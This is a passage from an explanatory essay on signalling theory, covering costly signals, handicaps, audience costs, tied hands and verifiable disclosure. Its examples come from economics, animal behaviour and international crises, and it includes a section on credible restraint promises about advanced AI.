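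Economists use D1 more than the intuitive criterion when there are more than two types. But both rules share a flaw that Joseph Stiglitz pointed out and Zeng illustrates with Spence's workers. Suppose only 10% of them are less able. If nobody studies, everyone earns 1.9. With separation, able workers would get only 1.5 after the cost of their education, and the others would get 1. Everyone prefers the outcome where nobody studies, but the intuitive criterion rejects it. Suppose a worker gets a token education of 0.15. A less able worker would end up with at most 1.85, less than the original 1.9, while an able one could end up with 1.925. Under the criterion, the employer should therefore take the token education as proof of ability.

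Stiglitz objects that this argument stops too soon. If a token education proved ability, a worker without one would look less able and earn 1. Less able workers would then get the token education too, since 1.85 is better than 1, and it would no longer prove ability. D1 has the same problem in an example with three types of worker, where it selects an outcome that gives them 1, 1.5 and 2, although all of them would get 2.1 if nobody studied.

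Zeng's own rule picks the equilibrium that is best for the strongest type. In the two-type example, able workers then use the costly signal to separate themselves only if more than half of all workers are less able. This prediction is more believable than the one it replaces, because it has strong types signal when weak types are common but not when they are rare.

### Must an honest signal be wasteful?

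Biologists developed a similar theory. In 1975 Amotz Zahavi argued that a peacock's train attracts mates because it is a handicap. The train makes survival harder, so a male that has survived with one must be in good condition. Zahavi later claimed that all reliable signals work this way and that the waste itself makes them reliable. His "handicap principle" was very controversial until *Biological Signals as Handicaps* (Grafen, 1990) gave it a mathematical form.

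In Grafen's model, males differ in a quality that females cannot see, and each male chooses how much to advertise. Grafen assumes that advertising is costly, that a male benefits if females think better of him, and that the cost of advertising a little more, relative to that benefit, is lower for better males. This last assumption is single crossing for a continuous range of types. He shows that there is then an evolutionarily stable outcome, meaning one in which no individual can do better by behaving differently, where better males advertise more and females judge every male correctly. Conversely, he proves that if better males advertise more in a stable outcome, and males benefit from a better opinion, then the signal must be honest, costly, and more costly at the margin for worse males.

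In one of Grafen's examples, a male's quality is his chance of surviving if he advertises as little as possible. Quality ranges from 0.2 to 0.8, and the number of mates a male attracts is proportional to the cube of his perceived quality. By Grafen's formulas, the best males advertise so much that their chance of survival falls from 0.8 to about 0.21, barely above the worst males' 0.2. A male of quality 0.5 falls to about 0.09. But the best males attract 64 times as many mates as the worst, which more than makes up for the risk.

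Grafen applied the same model to fights. A red deer stag roars before challenging the holder of a harem. If roaring is more exhausting for a stag with low reserves, the holder can judge the challenger's strength by his roar. Grafen did not claim to have shown that this is why stags roar, since "zoology is not an armchair subject". He also admitted that the model fits fights less well than courtship, because it treats the cost of a threat as fixed, when that cost depends on whether the opponent runs away or attacks.

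Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, accept Grafen's mathematics but deny that it vindicates Zahavi. A weak sender decides whether to cheat by comparing the cost of cheating with the gain, so the cost to honest, strong senders does not affect the decision. In the 10-point example, a signal that cost strong senders nothing and weak senders 12 points would be honest, even though no one would bear a cost to send it. A signal that cost both 5 points would be useless as evidence, because weak senders would still gain by sending it.

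Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2025) argue in *A general signalling theory* that honesty depends on how the extra costs of a stronger signal compare with its extra benefits for each type of signaller, which they call a trade-off. In their view, biologists should drop the word "handicap". They point out that in Grafen's model each male advertises at the level that is best for him, which is efficient rather than wasteful. They also list studies that failed to find the predicted costs in some standard examples, including the peacock's train and the begging calls of young birds.

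Much of this dispute is about what counts as a cost. Grafen knew of a 1985 model by Magnus Enquist in which animals honestly signal their strength at no cost. He considered it consistent with his own results, because a weak animal that claims to be strong risks a worse fight. Other biologists whom Számadó and colleagues quote already define costly signalling by the potential cost of faking. But Zahavi's claim that waste makes signals honest does not hold, so measuring how much energy honest animals use on a signal cannot show whether its cost makes it reliable. A better test is to make a weak animal give the signal for strength and see what happens to it.

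Experiments with people can be cleaner, because the experimenter can set all the costs. Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022), in *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, had 196 students in Budapest play a signalling game for money. Some were senders, and the computer randomly assigned them high or low quality in each round. The others were receivers, who decided whether to give senders a resource worth 1,200 forints. Receivers did well if they gave it to high-quality senders and kept it from low-quality ones.

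The experiment varied the price of the stronger signal for high-quality senders, who either paid 100 forints, paid nothing, or received 100 forints to send it. It also varied how much more the stronger signal cost than the weaker one. The difference was zero for both types, 1,500 forints for both, or 1,500 for low-quality senders and 200 for high-quality ones. Only the last arrangement should produce honesty, because the prize is worth more than 200 forints and less than 1,500.

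The second factor had a much larger effect on reliability than the first. This comparison is a little unfair, because the experimenters changed the second cost by up to 1,500 forints and the first by no more than 200. Signals were also highly reliable when honest senders were paid to send them, as long as cheating was expensive. This result is more telling, because it should not have happened if reliable signals had to be costly for honest senders.

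### Free badges and the cost of a beating

Strong animals can win by force, so they gain less than weak ones do from avoiding a fight. This can reverse the single-crossing condition. Hurd (1997), in *Is Signalling of Fighting Ability Costlier for Weaker Individuals?*, shows the consequences when two animals display at the same moment and then decide whether to attack or flee.

Suppose two animals are competing for food worth 10, and half of all opponents are strong. In a fight between equals, each animal loses 3 from fighting and wins the food half the time. A weak animal loses 10 if a strong one attacks it, while a strong animal loses only 1 when it beats a weak one. Each animal wears a free badge that marks it as strong or weak. Animals attack opponents with the same badge as their own, flee from those with a stronger badge, and give those with a weaker badge a chance to flee.

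A weak animal that signals honestly gets 0 against strong opponents and 5 − 3 = 2 against weak ones, an average of 1. If it wore the strong badge, weak opponents would flee and leave it 10, but strong ones would attack it as an equal and it would lose 10, an average of 0. The weak animal therefore does better by signaling honestly, even though the strong badge is free.

Now suppose the strong badge has a cost. An honest strong animal averages 6 before subtracting that cost. If it wore the weak badge and attacked everyone, it would average 5.5, because it would have to fight weak opponents that would otherwise have fled. So if the strong badge costs more than 0.5, strong animals will stop wearing it. Hurd concludes that in contests of this kind, a badge with a significant cost can be stable only as a mark of weakness. The result applies only to contests with simultaneous displays and minor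 prizes, but many status badges are used in such contests.

Real badges seem to depend on this kind of enforcement. House sparrows and Harris's sparrows have plumage badges that indicate fighting ability. According to *How online misinformation works* (Marsili, 2025), other birds harass, fight or exclude a bird whose badge they find to be misleading. In the paper wasp *Polistes dominula*, black facial markings vary with size and dominance. Elizabeth Tibbetts and James Dale altered these markings with paint in 2004 and staged contests between pairs of wasps that had never met. Winners were considerably more aggressive towards losers with altered faces than towards losers whose paint had left the pattern unchanged. Further experiments by Tibbetts and Amanda Izzo in 2010 suggest that a mismatch between a wasp's face and its behaviour provokes the attacks.

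These experiments show that false badges bring punishment, but punishment deters cheating only if it outweighs the gain. If a bluffer gains 10 whenever it goes unchallenged, and one opponent in four challenges it, bluffing benefits it unless it loses at least 30 per challenge. Opponents must also be willing to punish. They might be willing because, in Hurd's model, a strong animal attacks a bluffer just as it would attack any equal. Penn and Számadó argue that a badge enforced this way is not a handicap, because honest animals lose nothing extra by displaying it.

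Some bluffs succeed. A mantis shrimp that has just shed its shell is too soft to fight for its burrow, but it may raise its claws and threaten an intruder, as Rick Steger and Roy Caldwell reported in 1983. The intruder may retreat because it cannot easily tell a soft resident from a hard-shelled one without a fight, and a hard-shelled one is dangerous. This resembles the equilibrium with a 2-unit signal, in which receivers tolerate some bluffing because most of those who threaten can carry out their threats.

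### Low prices and deliberate handicaps

An established firm can use its prices to show a potential rival that it would be hard to compete with. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts analysed this in their 1982 paper *Limit Pricing and Entry under Incomplete Information*. In their model, the firm knows whether its costs are low or high, and the rival wants to enter the market only if they are high. The rival can see the firm's price but not its costs.

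Suppose the firm sells 10 − *p* units at a price of *p*, and keeping the rival out is worth 10 to it. Its most profitable price is 5 if each unit costs 0 to produce, and 7 if each costs 4. Charging any other price lowers its profit by the square of the difference. A high-cost firm that charged 5 would therefore lose 2² = 4 but gain 10 if this fooled the rival, so a price of 5 doesn't show that a firm has low costs. To show that, a low-cost firm has to cut its price to about 3.84. The cut costs it about 1.4, but charging the same price would cost a high-cost firm the full 10 it could gain by keeping the rival out.

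The low price stops a low-cost firm from being mistaken for a high-cost one, and customers pay less in the meantime. It does not keep out any rival that would have entered if it had known the firm's costs. There can also be a pooling equilibrium in which both kinds of firm charge 5, but only if low-cost firms are common enough that the rival stays out when it learns nothing from the price.

David Cooper, Susan Garvin and John Kagel tested a version of this game in the laboratory in *Signalling and Adaptive Learning in an Entry Limit Pricing Game* (1997). Players in the role of the established firm first chose what would have been best if no rival had been watching. High-cost players then learned to imitate low-cost ones. Where pooling was an equilibrium, play tended to settle there. Where it was not, rivals kept entering despite the imitation, and low-cost players eventually reached a separating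 equilibrium by trial and error, making choices that high-cost players could not profitably copy. A receiver should therefore be cautious about treating an inexperienced sender's first moves as carefully chosen signals.

A state may be able to prove its strength by handicapping itself. *Signaling Strength with Handicaps* (Reich, 2022) models a state that makes a demand and can also choose to fight at less than full strength. The handicap works as a signal if it does little harm to a strong state's chances of winning but ruins a weak state's.

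In the earlier dispute over a prize of 100, war reduces each side's payoff by 10, and the sender wins 70% of the time if it is strong and 40% if it is weak. This time the sender makes the demand. If the receiver knew the sender's type, it would give up to 80 to a strong sender and up to 50 to a weak one. Without handicaps, a weak sender can bluff by also demanding 80. Bluffing gives it 80 if the receiver yields and 30 if they fight, so the receiver must fight at least 60% of the time to make bluffing no better than demanding a safe 50.

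Now suppose that a handicap cuts a strong sender's chance of winning to 65% and a weak sender's to 10%. A strong sender with the handicap can demand 75. A weak sender that copied it would get 75 if the receiver yielded and an average net payoff of zero from a war, so the receiver needs to fight only a third of the time to deter copying. The strong sender's average payoff rises slightly, from 68 to 68.3, and its risk of war falls from 60% to 33%. Its demand is a little lower in this example, but Reich finds that strong states can reduce the risk of war without reducing their demands.

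A handicap signals strength only if some risk of conflict remains. If the receiver always yielded to a handicapped state, a weak state would never have to fight while handicapped, so weak states would adopt the handicap too.

Reich's main historical case is Abraham Lincoln's delay in freeing the Confederacy's slaves. Lincoln proposed the Emancipation Proclamation to his cabinet in July 1862, after a series of Union defeats. He expected it to hurt the Confederacy, but Secretary of State Seward warned that Britain and France, which were considering intervention, would see it as an act of desperation. So Lincoln waited until after the Union victory at Antietam. Reich interprets the delay as a handicap, since the Union showed confidence by fighting on without a useful weapon.

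Seward's advice is good evidence that leaders think about how restraint will look, but weaker evidence that restraint persuades anyone. European governments could take the delay as a sign of strength only if they believed Lincoln was able to issue the proclamation and was choosing not to. When he issued it, British newspapers still mocked it as his "last card", and two senior ministers renewed their calls for action.

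There is some experimental support for the underlying idea in individuals. *A signaling theory of self-handicapping* reports two experiments, with 400 participants in total, on people who deliberately make a task harder for themselves to look competent. They did this more often when the handicap was unlikely to change the result, and when it would impress a naive observer. Reich's theory requires the first finding, because a handicap is least likely to hurt someone who expects to win anyway.

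## Making statements of intent believable

Peaceful intent is harder to prove than strength, because a hostile agent can usually do whatever a peaceful one does, at least for a while. An aggressor that expects to be much stronger in five years has a good reason to spend those years keeping its promises. Intent can also change quickly. An army takes years to build, but a new leader can change a country's aims in a day. So even a receiver that could read the sender's mind today would have to guess what the sender will want later. (Fey and Ramsay showed that hidden strength is the greater obstacle to a peaceful bargain, but proof of strength at least stays true for longer.)

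A statement of intent may be a threat to fight or a promise not to. The sender can back either with a cost, and the effect depends on when the sender incurs that cost and whether it does so regardless of its later actions.

### Four kinds of cost

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two kinds of costly signal. A state sinks costs when it spends something it cannot get back whatever happens. It ties its hands when it arranges to suffer a penalty only if it fails to do what it said. For example, a leader who publicly vows to defend a province may do so knowing that abandoning it would lose votes.

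A state pays sunk costs now and unconditionally, and tied-hands costs later and conditionally. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) adds the two other combinations. A state pays installment costs later but unconditionally, as with the upkeep of a military base abroad. It pays reducible costs now but can recover some or all of them by doing what it said it would. Bomb shelters, for example, cost money at once but reduce a country's losses if it goes to war.

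Suppose a state threatens to fight for a province. Keeping the province unchallenged is worth 10 to it, losing it without a fight is worth 0, and fighting is worth −3 after allowing for the chance of victory. The threat is empty, because the state would rather give way. A signal that costs 5 changes these payoffs as follows, assuming that it does not affect who would win:

| Signal | No challenge | Fights | Backs down | Response to a challenge |
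|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | −3 | 0 | Backs down |
| Sunk cost (a distant military exercise) | 5 | −8 | −5 | Backs down |
| Installment cost (upkeep of a base) | 5 | −8 | −5 | Backs down |
| Tied hands (a public vow) | 10 | −3 | −5 | Fights |
| Reducible cost (bomb shelters) | 5 | −3 | −5 | Fights |

Sunk and installment costs lower every payoff by the same amount, so they don't change the state's later choice. They can only show the receiver that the state cares enough about the province to pay them. The vow and the shelters also change what the state will want to do, because the vow makes retreat worse and the shelters make war less bad.

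The state pays for the exercise, the base and the shelters, but the leader is the first to be penalized for breaking the vow. The vow is also the only signal in the table that brings no expense or penalty if it works. Fearon concluded that leaders should generally prefer tying hands to sinking costs, even though tying hands can lock them into a war.

A weakness of installment costs is that the state may be able to stop paying them, for example by closing the base next year. Its promise to keep paying then needs a further guarantee, which Quek suggests tied hands may have to provide.

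Most real signals mix several kinds of cost. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy imposed a naval blockade that he warned might last for months, which was partly an installment cost. He also evacuated the families of American personnel from the base at Guantanamo, which would have reduced the loss of life in a war. Khrushchev then received a Soviet military intelligence report that American hospitals had been ordered to prepare for casualties, just before he wrote to propose a settlement. But he also learned that American forces had gone on a higher alert and that an American journalist had spoken of an imminent attack, so nobody can say how much the hospital report influenced him.

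Quek tested the four kinds of cost on 1,707 American adults. Each read about a country that threatened war unless another withdrew from a disputed territory, and then rated how likely it was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). The signal cost 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly". The average ratings were:

| Kind of cost | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
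|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

For the first three kinds, a small cost was no more convincing than none. This fits Fearon's conjecture that a half-hearted signal may reveal a lack of resolve. Only reducible costs made threats more convincing at both levels. Quek suggests people find a threat believable when the sender can recover its money by carrying it out.

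The four threats in the first column were all free, yet their ratings ranged from 3.11 to 4.45, which is a reason for caution. That gap must come mostly from the wording, and it is larger than the effect of the highest cost in three of the four experiments. Reducible costs produced the steepest rise partly because they started lowest, and at a cost of 10 they were about as convincing as tied hands.

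### Mobilising troops

Mobilisation is a sunk cost, since a state has to pay and feed its soldiers whether or not they fight. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, points out that it also makes the state more likely to win. If the state in the first table spends 5 on troops whose help adds 10 to the value of fighting, then fighting is worth −3 + 10 − 5 = 2 and backing down is worth −5. The state would now rather fight than back down, so the troops have tied its hands without any vow to the voters. Unlike a vow, they also make war worse for the other side.

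In Slantchev's model, a defender mobilises first and a challenger can then mobilise against it. The defender then gives way or resists. If it resists, the challenger attacks or backs down. Each side's chance of winning is roughly its share of all the troops.

In one of his examples, with the figures multiplied by 100, the defender values a territory at 60 and would lose 20 by fighting. The challenger's valuation is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100, and it would lose 35 by fighting. The defender's best choice is to mobilise only 7. A challenger that values the territory at 33 or more then mobilises 33, which cuts the defender's chance of winning to about 18%, and the defender gives way.

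Some of these challengers are bluffing. Those with valuations between 33 and about 42, who make up 13% of the challengers that mobilise, would retreat if the defender resisted. The defender knows this but cannot tell which challengers are bluffing. Resisting would gain it 60 against a bluffer and lose it about 9 against any other challenger, so its average gain would be roughly zero.

Fearon found that leaders never bluff in equilibrium when a signal only sinks costs or only ties hands. If a signal only ties hands, a determined leader can set the penalty for retreat so high that no bluffer would dare match it, and never incurs that penalty because the opponent gives way. Troops cost money even when the opponent gives way, so a determined leader mobilizes fewer of them, a number that some bluffers can also afford.

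Credible signals do not always prevent war either, because they must also make fighting unattractive enough to the other side. In Slantchev's second example, fighting costs the challenger only 1, and the defender mobilises 25. The challenger would need to mobilise 50 to make the defender give way, which is worthwhile only if it values the territory at 55 or more. If its valuation is between 36 and 55, it prefers to mobilise fewer troops and fight. War therefore breaks out 19% of the time, even though the defender can by then work out exactly how much the challenger values the territory.

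In *Hand-Tying through Military Signals in Crisis Bargaining*, Post and Sechser used new data on threats in international crises to compare the military and political effects of mobilisation. They found that mobilisation makes a state's demands more effective, probably because it shifts the local balance of power rather than because it makes retreat politically embarrassing.

### Do leaders pay for backing down?

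An audience cost is the political damage a leader suffers at home for making a threat and then backing down. Fearon argued in 1994 that audience costs give democracies an advantage in crises, because an opponent knows that voters can remove a leader who is caught bluffing.

*Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz, 2007) provided the first direct evidence of audience costs, using experiments within opinion surveys. The costs existed under a wide range of conditions and rose with the level of escalation. They appeared throughout the population, but especially among politically active citizens, who have the most influence on policy. They seemed to arise because people care about the international reputation of their country or its leader.

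A leader who wants to use audience costs as a signal must also be able to control their size. Fearon's 1994 model assumes that leaders can increase these costs step by step before any fighting begins. But Trager and Vavreck (2011) point out in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* that Tomz found larger costs only for leaders who backed down after fighting had started. He found no evidence that a show of force beforehand affected the size of the costs.

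Voters may also care more about the policy than about a broken promise. *Promises or policies* (2014) tested this with international trade commitments and reported that only people with no opinion on trade policy reacted to learning that their leader had acted inconsistently with an earlier commitment.

The historical evidence is less favourable to the theory. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for audience costs in crises since 1945 and found hardly any. They found no case in which a public that opposed a hard line punished its leader for failing to carry out a threat. Where audience costs seemed to play a part, the public was already hawkish and might have resented a retreat even if the leader had made no threat. Authoritarian opponents also did not seem to think about democratic voters in the way the theory requires.

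Leaders rarely made threats that bound them to act. The Eisenhower administration, for example, promised to answer aggression "at places and with means of our own choosing", which left it free to do almost anything. Snyder and Borghard cite Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing's study of twentieth-century crises, which found no case of a threat committing a leader who was not already committed. Leaders who issued unambiguous ultimatums had almost always decided to fight already.

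Defenders of the theory reply that leaders who fear punishment for bluffing will avoid bluffs that might fail, so historians will find few leaders whom voters punished. Their rarity is therefore weak evidence against audience costs. But the theory also implies that leaders will try to commit themselves and that opponents will notice, and Snyder and Borghard found little sign of either.

Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, extends the objection to alliances. He argues that every alliance treaty since 1945 is worded so that a member can stay out of a war without violating the treaty. He thinks leaders would rather sink costs than tie their hands because they fear being unable to avoid the wrong war.

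This is the opposite of what Fearon recommended. One reason may be that leaders use threats partly to find out how far the opponent will go. A leader who makes a threat they can't back out of at the start of a crisis might later find that it commits them to a war nobody expected.

### Promising not to attack

To make a promise of peace believable, a sender must give itself something to lose by attacking, rather than by retreating. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines an especially hard case, in which rivals of the United States expect it to develop AI so powerful that it could get its way on everything indefinitely. Patell and Guest call this a decisive strategic advantage and say it is far from clear that it is possible. But a rival that expected the United States to gain one might attack first, so the United States would want to promise never to use such an advantage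 to threaten another country's survival.

Sunk costs cannot make a promise not to exploit an advantage believable. Suppose the United States would lose 30 in a preventive war, and exploiting its advantage would be worth 50 to an aggressive government and nothing to a restrained one. If the rival trusts it, a restrained government gains 30 by avoiding the war, while an aggressive one gains 80 by avoiding the war and then exploiting its advantage. The aggressive government would therefore accept a larger sunk cost to look peaceful, which reverses the single-crossing condition. Any sunk cost large enough to deter it would already deter the restrained government. Installment costs fail for the same reason.

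A penalty for breaking the promise can make it believable. If the penalty is 60, even an aggressive government keeps its word, because exploiting its advantage would leave it with 50 − 60 = −10. The rival can then rely on the promise without knowing which kind of government it faces.

If new AI systems made exploitation worth 500, an aggressive government would break the promise, accept the penalty of 60 and be 440 better off. Patell and Guest call this the power-shift problem. The penalty has to be large enough to deter the sender even when it has far more to gain, and it may also shrink in the meantime. Voters may forgive a broken promise to a foreign adversary if they benefit from it, and other countries may be unable to punish a state that no longer needs them. Takei concluded from a 2025 survey experiment that audience costs can make assurances credible. Patell and Guest cite this study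 but think that audience costs alone would probably be too small to restrain a state with a decisive advantage.

The second difficulty, the type-shift problem, is that a restrained government may become aggressive or lose power to an aggressive one. In Patell and Guest's model, the rival refrains from attacking only if the chance of such a shift is no greater than what it would lose from war divided by what it would lose if the United States exploited its advantage. If the rival would lose 30 from war and 100 from exploitation, it refrains only if the chance is 30% or less.

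Suppose each new American government has a 10% chance of being aggressive. There is then a 19% chance that at least one of the next two governments will be aggressive, which a rival can accept. Over four governments the chance is 34%, which is too high. A promise of restraint is therefore easier to believe if the rival expects to catch up before long, because the promise doesn't have to last indefinitely.

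### Removing the option to attack

A sender could also try to make an attack impossible, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. For example, the United States might build AI systems that lack the abilities needed for an attack, or that refuse to help with one. But developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse reliably, and a rival would need inspections to be sure there were no secret systems elsewhere. Even a system that refused to plan an attack might help invent a technology with military uses, or develop a successor without the same restrictions.

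Another proposal is the "active shield", a weapon that can fire only after the other side has attacked. It would have to detect attacks reliably, even if its owner faked one to unlock it or an enemy disguised one to keep it locked. A missile that disabled itself on entering the rival's airspace would be simpler, since it would only need to detect its location. With either weapon, the rival would have to be confident that the United States did not have enough unrestricted weapons to attack with those alone.

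Two further mechanisms leave an attack possible but make the penalty more certain:

- **Escrow:** The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country that it doesn't control, use them remotely, and forfeit them if it broke its promise. This is a reducible cost. But a state strong enough to overwhelm its rival might also recapture the chips, so the host would have to be ready to destroy them immediately.
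- **Automatic degradation:** A first strike by the United States could trigger the loss of some of its own assets, such as the power supply to military data centres. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a similar structure, because a formal complaint would bring back UN sanctions unless the Security Council voted to continue the relief.

Both still face the power-shift problem, because the loss of the chips or data centres must outweigh the gain from exploitation. Patell and Guest acknowledge that these ideas are far outside what governments would accept today. Reiter's findings suggest that this resistance will be hard to overcome, since leaders who insist on loopholes in alliance treaties are unlikely to give a machine control over their weapons.

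Patell and Guest also suggest more modest steps, such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how AI systems should behave, or requiring the president to consult Congress before a first strike. None of these would be enough alone, though several together might help. Some could backfire, because a rival might infer from new rules for AI-designed weapons that such weapons were on the way.

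### Does a rival's uncertainty help?

Patell and Guest are more hopeful about a rival that is unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States will get one, and whether the United States would exploit it. Their argument is informal, but the condition from their type-shift model can be used to test it.

If the rival that can tolerate a 30% chance of exploitation is certain that the United States will gain the advantage, it will hold off only if it thinks the chance of an aggressive government is 30% or less. Suppose instead that it sees a 60% chance that such an advantage is possible and, if so, a 60% chance that the United States will get it. The chance that the United States ever has the advantage is then 36%. The rival is reassured mainly by this uncertainty, and will hold off even if it thinks an aggressive government is 83% likely, because 0.36 × 0.83 is about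 0.30.

The result is much weaker when the rival has more to lose. If it would lose 1,000 from exploitation instead of 100, it can tolerate only a 3% chance of being exploited. With the same uncertainty about the advantage, the United States would have to convince it that the chance of an aggressive government was no more than about 8%. That is easier than the 3% needed if the advantage were certain, but still very demanding. Patell and Guest are concerned with threats to a country's survival, which may be closer to this case.

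Uncertainty also helps only if the rival would otherwise expect the worst. A rival that had dismissed the idea of a decisive advantage, or had been sure of American goodwill, would become more dangerous if it began to have doubts.

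## Showing evidence that can be checked

A sender that holds proof of its strength can show it. A firm can open its accounts to an auditor, and an army can let an enemy officer count its guns, as the Confederates did at Munfordville. Economists call this verifiable disclosure when the sender can withhold the evidence but cannot fake it. Kartik treats it as the opposite extreme from cheap talk, with most real claims somewhere in between.

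The sender can still say nothing, so the receiver has to decide what silence means.

### Why silence looks like weakness

Suppose a sender's strength is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, proof of it is free to show, and the sender wants to seem as strong as possible. If nobody showed proof, the receiver would assume a silent sender has the average strength, 50. Every sender above 50 would then gain by showing proof. Once they do, only senders below 50 stay silent, so the receiver's estimate for a silent sender falls to 25, and everyone above 25 shows proof. The estimate then falls to 12.5, then to 6.25, and the seventh estimate is below 1. Eventually, only a sender of strength 0 has nothing to gain from showing proof. This process is called unravelling.

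The argument comes from two 1981 papers, Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*. In Milgrom's version, a salesman has several pieces of data about a product, and a buyer decides how much to buy. The salesman can be as vague as he likes but cannot say anything false.

Milgrom proves the result without those steps. In equilibrium, the buyer cannot underrate any product, because the salesman would show the data and correct the mistake. But a buyer who follows Bayes' rule is right on average, so guesses that are too high must be offset by guesses that are too low. Since the buyer never guesses too low, the buyer cannot overrate any product either.

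Vagueness doesn't help the salesman. If he says a product "meets or exceeds" a standard, the buyer concludes that the product only just meets it. Milgrom calls this attitude "extreme skepticism". The same attitude also solves the problem of the pianist who could play badly on purpose. A sceptical listener assumes that she has played as well as she can, so she plays her best.

Babbling is less of a threat when evidence can be checked than in cheap talk. Milgrom rules it out because a buyer who was shown proof of quality would lose by ignoring it.

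### What stops the unravelling

Now suppose that showing proof costs the sender 15, perhaps because it has to stage a test. Everyone above 65 still speaks when the receiver reads silence as 50. The reading then falls to 32.5, so everyone above 47.5 speaks, and the cutoff goes on falling to 38.75, 34.4 and so on. But it never gets below 30. If everyone below a cutoff *x* is silent, the receiver reads silence as *x*/2, and a sender exactly at the cutoff must do equally well either way:

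*x* − 15 = *x*/2, which gives *x* = 30.

A sender that stays silent then gets 15. A sender of strength 40 gets 40 − 15 = 25 by showing its proof, so it does. A sender of strength 20 would get only 5 by showing its proof, so it stays silent, even though the receiver underrates it.

Like Spence's students, senders would be better off on average if the signal did not exist. The receiver's estimates average 50 whether or not senders can prove anything, but when they can, 70% of them pay 15.

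A receiver should also judge silence less harshly when the sender may have no evidence to show. Suppose one sender in ten has none, and showing evidence is free again. Senders with evidence now stay silent if their strength is below about 24. Out of 1,000 senders, the 100 without evidence have an average strength of 50. About 216 more are hiding their evidence, and they average 12. The silent senders as a group average 24, which is why a sender of that strength does equally well by showing its evidence or staying silent. So a 10% chance that a sender has no evidence raises the receiver's estimate of a silent sender's strength from 0 to 24. Even a 1% chance raises it to 9.

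*Advisors with Hidden Motives* (2021) calls this behaviour, in which the sender discloses only what is favourable enough, a "sanitization strategy", a term it traces to Ronald Dye's 1985 work. It hurts strong senders who lack proof, because the receiver treats a sender with a strength of 90 as a 24. It also gives senders a reason not to gather evidence, since nobody can demand the results of a test that was never run.

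Unravelling also depends on the receiver responding to every small difference in strength, and a receiver that can only concede or refuse may not do so. Suppose the receiver concedes if it expects a strength of at least 60, and every sender above 20 proves only that its strength is "at least 20". These senders average 60, so the receiver concedes to all of them and none has a reason to prove more. If they all revealed their exact strength, only those above 60 would win the concession. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) works out when a sender can do as well this way as it could by committing beforehand to a rule about what to reveal. This outcome is not guaranteed, because if the receiver took "at least 20" to mean exactly 20, the stronger senders would have to prove more.

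### How people read silence

In practice, unravelling is often incomplete. Most restaurants don't post their hygiene grades unless they have to, and film studios tend to keep their worse films from critics until release. This could be because disclosure is costly or because customers don't treat silence as bad news. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) separated these explanations in a laboratory experiment where disclosure was free and every sender had evidence.

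In one experiment, 324 people played 45 rounds in anonymous pairs. In each round, a computer showed the sender a number from 1 to 5, each equally likely. The sender either reported it truthfully or stayed silent, and the receiver then guessed it to the nearest half. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more for high ones. In theory, senders should report every number above 1, and receivers should guess 1 when they hear nothing.

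Some players kept the same role throughout and others switched at random. One group also learned the true number after every round.

| | Fixed roles, no feedback | Changing roles, no feedback | Changing roles, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senders who reported a 2 | 42% | 43% | 50% |
| Senders who reported a 3 | 82% | 78% | 85% |
| True number behind silence (average) | 1.73 | 1.80 | 1.68 |
| Receivers' guess after silence (average) | 2.24 | 2.28 | 1.90 |
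| True number, last 15 rounds | 1.59 | 1.67 | 1.46 |
| Receivers' guess, last 15 rounds | 2.18 | 2.09 | 1.50 |

Senders reported 4s and 5s roughly 95% of the time, as the theory predicts. But when there was no feedback, more than half of the senders with a 2 hid it. They were right to, because receivers overestimated withheld numbers. When asked afterwards, receivers thought senders had reported only about 30% of the 2s.

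Receivers who played one more round for ten times the money did about as badly as before. Showing players how often everyone in their session had reported each number didn't help either. Receivers did improve when they learned the truth after each guess, round after round. Many players who were naive as receivers had been shrewd as senders, so they apparently understood why someone would hide a number but failed to apply this when they were receivers.

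This is a warning for anyone judging a rival. A government seldom learns how strong a silent opponent was, and it almost never gets that feedback 45 times in a row. But governments also employ analysts who are paid to be suspicious, so students guessing numbers may be a poor guide to how trusting governments are.

Competition between senders can partly make up for a trusting receiver. Sheth (2019), in *Disclosure of information under competition*, ran a similar game with 173 people and no feedback. In one version, two senders faced the same receiver, who picked a favourite. The computer then paid only one sender, choosing the favourite with 75% probability. Senders in this version reported 41% of their 2s and 85% of their 3s, compared with 25% and 71% when there was only one sender. Receivers were no more sceptical of silence than with one sender, but they earned more because senders stayed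 silent less often.

### Designing a check

How much a check proves depends on who chooses what to look at. Suppose a state has ten missile launchers, and its rival thinks it equally likely that nine of them work or that only five do. Only two can be tested. If the state picks them, both will work in either case, and the rival learns nothing. If the rival picks them at random, both will work 80% of the time when nine of the ten work, but only 22% of the time when five do. If both work, the probability the rival assigns to nine working launchers rises from 50% to 78%.

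Milgrom studied the case where the sender, a salesman, chooses which data to show a buyer. If the buyer has time to look at only some of the data, there is an equilibrium in which the salesman shows the most favourable pieces. The buyer then assumes that the rest are no better than the worst piece shown.

The receiver will trust its own inspectors most, but they may see things that the sender would rather hide. If the Union commander at Munfordville had decided to fight on, he would have known from his inspection where the Confederate guns were. An outside inspector whom both sides trust can give away less by reporting only a verdict.

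A demonstration can reveal less than an inspection. A test flight shows that a missile can fly at least a certain distance without showing how its engine works. But some capabilities lose their value once a rival has seen them at all, and some governments refuse inspections because they want rivals to stay unsure.

Secure multi-party computation, a cryptographic technique, lets several parties calculate a result from their private data without showing the data to one another. In principle, two rivals could find out which has more missiles and learn nothing else. But the technique doesn't verify the figures each rival enters, so someone would still have to count the missiles to check them.

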